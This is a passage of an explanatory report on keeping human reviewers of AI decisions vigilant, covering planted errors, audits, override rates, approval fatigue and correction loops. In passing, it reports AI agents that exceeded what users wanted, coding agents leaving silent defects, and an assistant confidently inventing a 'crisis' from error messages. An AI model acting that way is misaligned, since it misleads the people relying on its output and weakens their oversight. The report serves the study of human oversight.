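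People may keep catching more errors for a short time after the planting stops. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a study by Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained airport screeners. Threats were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. The screeners detected more threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the last, though practice may account for part of it. Carnegie Mellon University reports an experiment in which people's error rate also dropped when they encountered more threatening events in the same amount of time. The error rate was still 25% with 25 events, and most of the events they missed were blatant, such as somebody brandishing a knife.

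| Study | What it used | Did it compare work with and without plants? |
|---|---|---|
| Cormier and Fobes | A plan for eight hours without plants, then two weeks with them | It planned to, but without a control group |
| Hofer and Schwaninger | TIP records over 7 and 16 months | No |
| Meuter and Lacherez | TIP records from sessions of up to 30 minutes | No |
| Laboratory experiment, 2020 | Test images, 12.5% or 50% with threats | No, but it compared two rates of threats |
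| Field study, 2023 | TIP records over four months | No |
| Buser and colleagues | TIP records and covert tests over four years | No |

### How many plants make a score

Airports use TIP scores to judge individuals. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. A score with these consequences should reflect skill more than luck.

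A single day's plants mostly measure luck. If the claims reviewer's true hit rate is 75%, they will catch all six plants on about 18% of days and three or fewer on about 17%. A supervisor who looked at one day's results might praise or reprimand the same person for the same standard of work. The usual 95% margin of error for $n$ plants is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

With $h$ at 0.75, that comes to about 35 percentage points for 6 plants (roughly, because the formula is inaccurate for so few) and 8 points for 120. At six plants a day, 120 take 20 working days. That many plants are enough to tell a hit rate of 0.80 from one of 0.60, but not from one of 0.75.

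Hofer and Schwaninger examined the scores of 333 cabin-baggage screeners. If the scores reflect skill, people who do well on even-numbered days should also do well on odd-numbered days. The correlation was only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven months, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the screeners had very high scores, so there was little difference between them to measure. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, whose plants were harder to detect, the correlation was 0.70 over one month and 0.94 over 16 months.

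Buser and colleagues did a similar analysis with about 1.2 million plants and 728 screeners. When the plants were difficult enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect the individual screener, which took 214 plants on average over the four years. The number needed grew as the hit rate rose and the screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last half-year it was 324, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. The rising scores don't prove that the screeners had become better at finding weapons, because they may have become familiar with the pictures.

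The scores gave some indication of how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners whose hit rate on plants was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of plants than of covert test items, so someone who catches 90% of plants probably catches fewer than 90% of real weapons. For the same reason, the insurer could use scores on plants to compare reviewers or follow one reviewer over time, but it shouldn't use them to estimate how many of the AI's real errors get through.

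Even a precise hit rate needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage data, the rate of non-TIP alarms ranged from 0% for one screener to 19% for another, so some of the difference in hit rates may come from how readily screeners stop bags. The insurer could allow for this by auditing every real decision the reviewer rejects. After the update, there are about seven of these a day, so auditing them all would cost about €71 and would give the insurer the false-alarm rate it needs to calculate d′.

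### Meeting failures in training

An organisation can also stage failures in training, where a missed error harms nobody. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants only heard that the aid could be wrong, while others also saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis, a direct measure of verification effort that most of the airport studies lack.

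People who experienced the aid's failures during training checked more than people who had only heard about them. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the training did not clearly reduce the number who followed a wrong diagnosis the aid later gave. With so few participants, only a large reduction would have shown up.

The result supports showing new reviewers failures instead of just warning them. It doesn't show how long the benefit lasts through months of correct output. In the experiment with coding agents described earlier, a visible failure seemed to lose its effect after a single correct task, though only 11 cases support that. If the effect fades that fast, one session of staged failures at the start of a job would achieve little, and an organisation would need to repeat the session or plant errors in the work.

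### Problems with planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors and then look for those instead of real ones. To test for this possibility, the FAA planned to compare screeners' performance on fictional and real threats (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*). Two decades later, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport's threat image projection (TIP) system. By their ratings, 34% of the images had a technical flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

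In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then measured how much such flaws help screeners. They had 83 other screeners search the same images, with and without the threats. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate on planted threats would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without the badly aligned ones, so flaws of this kind inflate scores only slightly.

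Planted errors could be easier to spot in written work. An old claim might cite a withdrawn policy version or give a reason for refusal that the current AI never uses. The insurer can reduce this problem by copying the AI's recent errors instead of inventing new ones. It can also plant some correct decisions and see whether reviewers reject them more often than ordinary correct ones, which would suggest that something reveals which cases are planted. Cormier and Fobes planned a similar check with harmless images.

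Planting copies of past errors, even perfect ones, tests only for errors that somebody already knows about. Each library at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied held about 1,000 images, which showed about 250 items from four angles each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. That may be enough for knives, but an AI can change overnight. An update might remove every type of error in the insurer's library and introduce a new type. A reviewer could then catch nearly all the plants while missing the new errors. Adding more plants of the old kind won't help, so the insurer still needs random audits, which can find the new errors and supply fresh plants.

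Planted errors will probably also make people reject more good output. Whether that is worth it depends on the reviewer's starting hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose planted errors move the reluctant reviewer from a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.004 to 0.80 and 0.02. After the update, this reviewer would catch 0.8 more real errors a day and wrongly reject 3.1 more correct decisions. At the earlier costs, the insurer would save €80 a day from the extra catches, lose €31 to the extra wrong rejections, and spend €12 on the reviewer's time checking the six planted errors. But a reviewer who was already at 0.80 and 0.02 might become too ready to reject, as can happen with outcome feedback, and the insurer would then lose money.

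Some reviewers will resent an employer who tries to catch them out, especially if one bad day counts against them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that frequent feedback should motivate screeners, but they base this on general research into feedback and did not test it. The insurer could avoid the most obvious grievances by telling reviewers that it plants errors (the screeners in the four-year study knew they were being tested) and by waiting for a hundred or more results before judging anyone.

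A missed plant is much more dangerous at an insurer than at an airport, where it disappears from the screen and leaves the bag unchanged. An insurer is left with a wrong decision that a reviewer has approved. A reviewer who catches 75% of six plants a day misses an average of 1.5 a day, or 30 in 20 working days. If the plants are altered decisions on real claims, someone could be wrongly refused. Fictional claimants are safer, but their cases could still end up in the insurer's error statistics or in the data it uses to retrain the AI.

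The software should therefore hold back every plant automatically, whatever the reviewer decides. If the insurer alters a real claim, it must also send the claim back to the reviewer with the AI's original decision, just as the screener examines the bag again without the plant. This isn't possible when a person approves the actions of an AI agent that can immediately delete files or send payments, so those plants belong in a simulated copy of the system.

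### Planted errors in AI review

Two experiments described earlier, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) and the 2025 trial with pharmacists, gave deliberate errors to people reviewing AI output. But the errors were meant to measure checking, and every participant received them, so neither experiment shows whether planting errors keeps people alert in live work.

The proposal to plant errors among an AI's live decisions, so that reviewers keep checking, is borrowed from airports. The two experiments are a poor guide to the results an insurer would get, because they made errors far more common than a workplace could. To reach the 21% error rate that the pharmacists saw, the insurer would have to add about 48 planted errors a day to the claims reviewer's 200 decisions. With six a day, the reviewer would still approve long runs of correct decisions between errors.

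## Measuring how reviewers behave

Planting errors and auditing decisions both require somebody to know the right answer. An insurer can measure its reviewers' behaviour without that knowledge, because their software can record how long each case stays open, which documents they look at and what they decide. These figures are cheap to collect and available immediately, but they don't directly measure whether reviewers catch the AI's errors, which is what the insurer needs to know.

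### Time, overrides and questions

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The remedies they list include three signals that an organisation could monitor to detect this.

Review time is one measure of how reviewers behave. Mitchell and colleagues would worry if reviews got shorter while the approval rate stayed the same, or if reviewers took no longer over complex work than over simple work. The second sign is more informative because practice can also make reviews shorter. Suppose four-fifths of a claims reviewer's cases are short and take 1.5 minutes each, and the rest are long and take 6 minutes. The average is 2.4 minutes. A reviewer who later spends 2.4 minutes on every claim has the same average but has probably stopped reading the long ones properly. A dashboard would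 need to plot review time against the number of pages or documents to show this.

The second signal is the override rate. Mitchell and colleagues take it as a sign of growing acquiescence when a reviewer disagrees with the AI less often over time, or less often on complex work. It could also mean that the AI has improved, and there is no way to tell which from the override rate alone.

The third signal, which is the paper's own proposal, is whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. A claims reviewer who used to open the medical report before confirming the refusal of an operation, and no longer does, has changed in a way that neither practice nor a better AI fully explains. (They may have learned that the report rarely matters.)

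The paper argues for a position and does not test whether any of these signals predicts missed errors. It calls measures "indirect" if they detect a problem without solving it.

### Activity is not detection

The closest thing to a test is the study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were mostly confident but missed 43 of 71 silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded far more than an ordinary employer could, including typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity, so their data show which signals were associated with catching a defect.

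Typing speed, deletions and cursor travel were about the same whether people fixed the defect or missed it. The clearest difference in the keyboard and cursor data was the share of time people spent without typing, which was 62% on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people who fixed the defect may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Software that treats a lack of typing as idleness would misclassify some of the best reviewing, though in an office it can also mean that someone has left their desk.

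The number of checks was also a poor guide, because people checked very different things and a log would record each as a check. One participant ran the supplied tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran those. A third noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capitalization, tried it, and found that the code failed.

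This is a problem for the evidence-seeking signal, at least if an organisation measures it by counting requests. A reviewer who asks the AI "are you sure?" about every high-stakes claim would score well. In the coding study, success depended on finding evidence that could expose the particular defect. Most failures happened because people didn't look in the right place, and relatively few because they misread the evidence once they had it.

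The insurer can make a similar measurement for any error an auditor finds, to help tell complacency from skill loss. The auditor notes which document would have exposed the error and checks the log to see whether the reviewer opened it. If not, the reviewer needs to check more or to know where to look. If the reviewer opened it and still approved the decision, they may have lost the skill to judge it, or never had it.

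Longer time on task was also associated with detection in the coding study, but that time included any spent on repairs. A claims reviewer who rejects a decision and writes out the reasons will also take longer. A fair comparison would use only the time before the reviewer decides, which the coding study did not report separately.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence ratings, but only when compared with the same person's other thoroughness ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough (on a five-point scale) for the one they caught. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than those who gave themselves low ratings. A dashboard might therefore reasonably compare a reviewer's ratings with their own past ratings, but ranking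 reviewers against each other would mostly compare how generously they rate themselves.

The more intrusive measurements added very little. Across all participants, people made fewer and smaller eye movements when they fixed a defect. Among the 16 who fixed one defect and missed one, these differences were no longer significant, but their eyes settled on something more times per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not differ reliably between success and failure. This was one small study of short tasks, and whole-task averages could hide brief lapses, but the results give employers no good reason to track reviewers with cameras or heart monitors.

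### What the override rate leaves out

A reviewer rejects some wrong outputs and some correct ones, so the override rate $r$ is

$$r = ph + (1-p)f$$

where $p$ is the AI's error rate, $h$ the reviewer's hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The dashboard shows $r$, and the other three are unknown. Many combinations give the same answer. With $f$ at 0.02, an improved AI ($p$ = 2%) and a reviewer at their best ($h$ = 0.80) produce an override rate of 3.6%. So do the old AI ($p$ = 5%) and a reviewer who now catches only a third of its errors.

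| | Better AI | Slacker reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate, $p$ | 2% | 5% |
| Hit rate, $h$ | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| False-alarm rate, $f$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Override rate | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Rejections that are right | 45% | 47% |
| Approvals that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Wrong decisions let through per day | 0.8 | 6.7 |

Knowing the AI's error rate, $p$, would help the insurer estimate $h$, but the insurer would also need to know the false-alarm rate, $f$, precisely. If $p$ is 2% and the override rate is 3.56%, then $h$ is 0.80 if $f$ is 0.02, but only 0.31 if $f$ is 0.03. A small error in $f$ has this large effect because 98% of the outputs are correct, so wrongful rejections make up more than half of all rejections.

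The table also shows that auditing the rejections can't distinguish the two situations, because a little under half of the rejections are right in both. The situations differ almost entirely in the approvals.

### Auditing what reviewers approved

Suppose an auditor independently re-examines a random sample of the decisions that the reviewer approved. The share of approvals that are wrong is

$$a = \frac{p(1-h)}{1-r}$$

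which is 0.4% with the better AI and 3.5% with the slacker reviewer. In 100 audited approvals, the auditor would expect to find 0.4 errors in the first case and 3.5 in the second. If the insurer raises an alarm at two or more, it will catch the slacker reviewer about 86% of the time and wrongly suspect the good one about 6% of the time. With 200 approvals and an alarm at three errors, those figures are about 97% and 5%. At €10 an audit the larger sample costs €2,000, and at 40 audits a week it takes five weeks.

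If the insurer audits the rejections as well, it can estimate everything. Let $b$ be the share of rejections that are right. Then

$$p = rb + (1-r)a, \qquad h = \frac{rb}{p}, \qquad f = \frac{r(1-b)}{1-p}$$

Estimating $h$ accurately takes far more work than raising an alarm, though. Suppose the auditor finds one error in 200 approvals. The true rate could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8%, and with the other figures as in the first column, the hit rate could be between 0.38 and 0.99. The insurer could conclude that serious slackness is less likely, but little more. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would give a much better figure for the department, which may be all the insurer needs to decide on staffing or training.

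The auditor should reach a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's approval. Otherwise the audit repeats the first review, with the same tendency to agree.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents ask for approval much more often than a claims system does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. People can get so many of these requests that they stop reading them, which is usually called "approval fatigue."

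Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rise could mean that users have grown more careless, that the agent has improved, or that users have changed which requests they see. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

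The 97% figure is even less informative about dangerous commands. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command and a user who catches none could have override rates of 3.0% and 2.9%, because nearly all rejections would be of harmless commands the user didn't want.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, and takes this as evidence that they review plans more carefully than single commands. This is plausible because plans come up less often and are easier to relate to what the user wants. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without finding a mistake. If poor plans are more common than bad commands, users would also reject plans more often even if they reviewed both with equal care.

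The post's strongest evidence comes from a test with planted errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

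This is a steep decline within one sitting if the early and late testers were otherwise alike, but they may not have been. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already handled 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The post also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the late testers were paying less attention or had become more reluctant to refuse.

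People may do better in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make an automated check (auto mode) the default for many users. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, even triple the testers' 13.6% hit rate would be poor, and these commands were obviously dangerous, unlike the silent defects in the coding study.

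Anthropic responds to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. In auto mode, a separate model judges each risky action, and the agent consults the user only if it gets stuck or needs approval, for instance after three blocked actions in a row. Whether this improves safety depends on how carefully the user was checking before. Anthropic acknowledges in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, because an early version of the check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Auto mode would clearly be a gain for the average tester in the later study. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

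Hospitals have had a similar problem for longer. Clinical software warns doctors about risks such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and they can accept or override each warning. Here the worry is a high override rate, because an override means ignoring the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used health records to test two explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded by the amount and complexity of their work and by the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they might grow numb to an alert they have seen many times. The study found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones, but it found no sign that they grew numb to a newly introduced alert over time.

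If this carries over to AI agents, removing repeated and pointless requests should do more good than urging people to read every one. That remains untested, and an override is an ambiguous measure in hospitals too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. One had opened the record for a specific reason and the alert was not a priority at that moment, so dismissing it may have been sensible. Some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey would show that these staff had little fatigue, even though they were ignoring the system altogether.

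### Showing people their own figures

The figures described so far are for the organisation. It can also show them to reviewers as feedback, in the hope that someone who sees they spend 40 seconds on a ten-page claim will slow down.

The coding study comes closest to testing this with a current kind of AI. Participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain the gain. They went beyond the compulsory check about as often as before, in 92% of the silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. A dashboard that counted checks would not have shown this improvement. Participants' average confidence hardly changed after they saw their failures, going from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

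But these people saw whether their solutions worked, not how long they had spent or how often they had disagreed with the agent. No experiment seems to have shown human reviewers their own review times or override rates and then counted the AI errors they missed.

Health care has a large body of research on audit and feedback, in which someone compares a professional's work with a standard, such as a doctor's prescriptions with a guideline, and sends the professional the results. *Audit and feedback*, a review by Ivers and colleagues for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 140 trials in its 2012 edition and 292 in its 2025 update. In the update, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the desired practice by about 6 percentage points on average, though effects varied widely between trials. The 2012 edition found that feedback tended to work better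 when performance was initially poor, when it came from a supervisor or colleague, when people received it more than once and both in person and in writing, and when it included clear targets and an action plan.

A gain of that size would help, but it would not be enough to fix a failing reviewer's performance. If the reviewer's hit rate rose from 0.60 to 0.66 at launch, they would catch 0.6 more errors a day and still miss 3.4. The actual gain may be smaller, because the trials mostly measured actions that show up in records, such as ordering a recommended test. For the claims reviewer, the equivalent is opening the invoices. They must then notice the error, which people in the coding study sometimes failed to do.

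*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from research on many kinds of task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task, and helps less or does harm when it directs their attention to themselves. This explanation is less certain than the finding, but it fits the common experience of working badly while worrying about a boss's opinion.

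On this theory, "you rank ninth out of ten reviewers" is a poor message, and "you approved three wrong refusals last month, and checking the hospital invoice would have caught two of them" is a better one because it names the task and contains a plan of action. An override rate is hard to turn into such a message. A reviewer who learns that their rate has fallen from 5.9% to 3.6% can't tell whether to change anything, and may start rejecting more decisions to be safe.

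### Gaming and surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues give two warnings about these measures. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer can reuse the data for purposes such as performance evaluation. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

All three signals are easy to game. A reviewer can leave a claim on the screen while answering email, or open every document and read none. Gaming the override rate is worst because it damages the work. After the update, a slack reviewer with a hit rate of 0.33 has an override rate of about 2.6%. They could reach a target of 3.6% by rejecting roughly two more decisions a day at random, almost all of which would be correct. The insurer would lose about €19 a day, and the reviewer would catch one additional error about every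 two months.

An honest reviewer might do much the same if the insurer punishes people for low override rates. Rejecting a doubtful claim then becomes the safe choice, and $f$ rises.

An audit of random approvals is harder to game, because the reviewer doesn't know which decisions the auditor will pick and can improve the result only by letting fewer errors through. Planted errors are also harder to game if reviewers can't recognise them. It therefore makes sense to use the log to decide where to look, and then an audit to check whether anything is wrong. If review times on long claims fall sharply, the insurer could audit 100 of those approvals before it speaks to any reviewers about their work.

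Mitchell and colleagues say more work is needed on how best to use behavioural monitoring given these risks, and they do not offer a set of safeguards specifically for it. Some of their other proposals would help. They suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors. They want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, reward good oversight, and stop people from approving outputs when they benefit from the approval. They also recommend combining several measures, including breaks and rotations that work even when a reviewer's judgement has already slipped.

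The insurer could go further by collecting only what it will use, showing reviewers their own data first, reporting most figures for the department as a whole, and promising in writing not to use review times to decide pay or dismissals. Nobody seems to have tested whether such promises make reviewers behave more naturally under monitoring. They would at least keep reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness informative, as such ratings were in a study where participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

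Productivity targets may affect reviewers' behavior more than anything on the dashboard. Suppose a reviewer has a quota of 200 claims a day and spends 1.5 minutes on each short claim and 6 on each long one. If long claims rise from a fifth of the total to two-fifths, the day's work takes 11 hours instead of 8. If the insurer keeps the quota and also asks for six minutes on every long claim, the reviewer has to skimp somewhere, and will probably do it where the log doesn't record it.

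## Using reviewers' corrections to repair the AI

When a claims reviewer corrects an AI's decision, they fix only that claim. If the AI mistakes a foreign hospital's nightly invoices for duplicates, it will probably do the same on the next such claim, and someone will have to catch it again. Closed-loop correction means using reviewers' corrections to change the AI, then telling the reviewers what changed. Changing the AI can remove the error permanently. Telling reviewers may also keep them checking, because they can see that their corrections made a difference, but there is much less evidence for this.

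### From a correction to a repair

A complete loop has six steps:

1. The reviewer catches an error.
2. The reviewer records what kind of error it is ("separate nights treated as duplicates") instead of just changing the decision.
3. Somebody confirms that the AI was wrong and looks for a pattern.
4. Developers change the AI, its instructions or the software around it.
5. They test the change, both on similar claims and on others that it might have damaged.
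6. Somebody tells the reviewer what changed.

Suppose the invoice mistake affects one claim in 400, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors. Ten reviewers who each handle 200 claims a day would together handle five affected claims a day and miss the error in one. If each missed error costs the insurer €100, correcting one claim saves €100 once, while repairing the AI saves €100 every working day.

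Hospitals have long run a similar system, in which staff report errors and near misses so that managers can fix the causes. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* that hospitals typically receive thousands of reports a year, but only 32% to 65% of reports contain useful information about causes, follow-up procedures vary, and the people who file reports rarely hear back. In the survey *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa*, 86.2% of staff who had reported a bad reaction to a drug said they had received no feedback from a regulator.

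### Learning from reports of failures

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes Deblinder, an early tool for the middle steps. It helps developers find patterns in people's written descriptions of AI failures. The researchers tried it on a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, which was right more than 99% of the time. Online workers looked at photographs the model had got wrong and explained why they thought it had failed. The researchers collected 163 of these reports, and another 55 on a model that captioned pictures of animals and often mentioned a nonexistent frisbee when a dog was standing.

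Deblinder picks out common phrases and places similar ones close together on a map. Ten people with experience in machine learning used it to look for the glasses model's weak spots. Seven suggested thin, clear or missing rims, and five suggested dark or tinted lenses.

Developers need to test such suggestions, because the reports cover only failures. Ten reports about clear frames don't show that the model does worse on clear frames than on others. People can also misjudge the cause, for instance by blaming clear frames when the problem is that the glasses sit low on the face. At the insurer, a reviewer may be right that a refusal was wrong but mistaken about why the AI refused the claim.

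Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the model with 673 new photographs that showed the suspected weak spots. At almost every size of training set, this model did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary new photographs, though extra photographs of either kind helped less as the training set grew. So people's reports can lead to useful repairs. But the workers saw only known failures, so the study did not test whether they would have caught the errors themselves. The process also had no step for telling the workers what had changed.

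### One agent system in daily use

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a loop in a working personal assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and messages. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators looked normal. In one, error messages got into the material for a nightly digest, and the language model turned them into a confident analysis of a "crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face.

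Somebody reading the output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that the tests caught immediately would not have counted as silent.

The record also shows how narrow repairs fail. Somebody added a missing line for loading necessary code to one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. When Wu turned a lesson into an automatic check of all the code, the problem did not recur during the study.

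Wu then reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the automated audit would not have fully prevented any of them, though it might have given some warning of two. Checks added afterwards largely blocked repeats of 13. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem beforehand. The insurer should likewise expect repairs to stop old errors from returning, but reviewers will still have to find new ones.

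In an October follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate some of the human reading. The automated observer caught all six examples of known failures but none of four new kinds. It also had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the beginning of a complete document and reported that the document was cut off.

All of this comes from one small system. Its owner classified the incidents with an AI assistant, without independent checks, and the 70% is a rough estimate. The owner also read the output, oversaw the repairs and saw the results, so nobody had to send a message telling the reviewer what had been repaired. The owner kept reading the output as a user for half an hour a week, and continued to find more problems that way than the automation did. That fits the idea that visible repairs sustain effort, but an owner who writes papers about the system's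 failures would probably have kept reading anyway.

### Does seeing a repair keep people checking?

None of the experiments with AI described so far answers this question. An experiment would need to give two groups of reviewers the same repaired AI, tell only one group what its corrections had changed, and count the new errors each group caught. The closest evidence comes from the 2020 study, in which people who corrected a system judged it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. This suggests that people may not notice a repair unless somebody points it out.

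Hospital staff often say that getting no feedback discourages them from reporting. A doctor interviewed for *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, said that "there's not much motivation in filling those in" without knowing what happens to the reports. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31.3% of staff said that a lack of feedback discouraged them. But almost as many (30.3%) blamed long and complicated forms, so giving feedback may help no more than shortening the forms.

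People's behaviour is better evidence than their statements. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* describes a 30-month programme for trainee doctors that introduced four measures one after another.

| Measure introduced | Average reports per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.6 | – |
| More education | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Involving the organisation's leaders | 8.8 | 3.0 |
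| Replies to the residents | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| Payment | 16.6 | 4.3 |

The paper attributes the most significant increase in reports to the replies telling residents what had changed because of their reports, but its own figures show larger increases with education and with payment. The differences between the measures were not statistically significant, and without a control group we can't tell how much reporting would have risen anyway.

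Teaching alone might produce such a rise. In a controlled study, *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, reports from residents at the hospital that ran a safety course rose from 19 to 44 over eight months and remained higher for another eight months, but some of the rise came from residents who had not taken the course.

Such gains can also fade. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a campaign of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders at one medical centre. Reports there rose far above those at two comparison centres, then gradually declined during the study. Replies to reporters might have kept reporting high, but the abstract doesn't list them among the measures.

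The SAFE Loop is a more complete attempt. Nurses help choose one type of medication error to work on, learn to write more informative reports, and report that error for a set period. Investigators look into the causes, managers plan changes, and the nurses hear about both. Seferian and colleagues tested it in small pilots without control groups and found that it was practical and nurses liked it. When they described the pilots in 2025, a randomised trial in 20 nursing units was under way. The trial compares safety lapses as well as reporting rates, according to *U.S. Funds Effort to Improve Incident Reporting*, an announcement by Cedars-Sinai, the hospital that developed the programme. That is a better test than counting reports, but a good result would not show how much of the benefit came from telling nurses about the causes and planned changes.

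Incident reporting in aviation, shipping and nuclear power raises the same difficulty. Seferian and colleagues point to its long and successful use in these industries. Its goals include feedback to frontline staff, but also systematic investigation and prompt action, so we can't tell from the success of the whole system what the feedback contributes.

Evidence about reporting errors is also only partly relevant to checking for them. A nurse who reports an error has already noticed it, whereas a claims reviewer has to find it first. Replies might persuade the reviewer to record errors they would otherwise have just corrected, but not to check more invoices.

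Replies are still worth sending because they take little effort and help reviewers decide where to look. A reviewer who learns that the AI now compares the dates on hospital invoices can spend less time on duplicates and more on other errors. The reply should be sent only after the developers have tested the repair, or the reviewer may stop looking for an error that is still there.

### When fewer reported errors mean worse checking

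An error dashboard based on reviewers' confirmed reports leaves out the errors they missed. If the AI's error rate is $p$ and the reviewers' hit rate is $h$, the dashboard shows

$$p \cdot h$$

At launch, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so the dashboard shows an error rate of 4%. The table compares two ways that rate could fall, assuming 200 decisions a day.

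| | Launch | Better AI | Worse checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate, $p$ | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Hit rate, $h$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Errors reported per day | 8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Error rate on the dashboard | 4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Errors missed per day | 2 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

A manager could easily mistake worse checking for a better AI. The AI is as bad as before, and a careful check would still save €4 and cost €2. But by the earlier calculation, a check pays for itself only if the AI is wrong more than 2.5% of the time, so the dashboard's 1.7% seems to justify less checking. If the manager then gives reviewers less time, the hit rate will probably fall again, and so will the dashboard figure. If reviewers approved everything unread, the dashboard would show no errors.

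The insurer's replies to its reviewers can spread the same mistake. If it thanks them because "reported errors have fallen by more than half", it may encourage them to relax just when they have stopped catching errors.

Hospitals tend to treat a rise in incident reports as a good sign. The programme for trainee doctors set a goal of more than 13 reports a month and counted a rise as success, because so many incidents go unreported. In the Kuwaiti survey, 77.4% of staff had not filed a report in the previous year. An AI team that treats a fall in reports as good news is assuming that its reviewers still look for errors and report them.

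In the October study, the automated observer raised no alerts during 12 days of live use. Wu had committed in advance to treating a quiet period as an absence of evidence, and reported the observer's precision (the share of its alerts that are right) as undefined rather than claiming a perfect record. The insurer could adopt a similar rule and not count a fall in reported errors as an improvement until an independent audit of approvals confirms it.

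### When repairs leave only the hard errors

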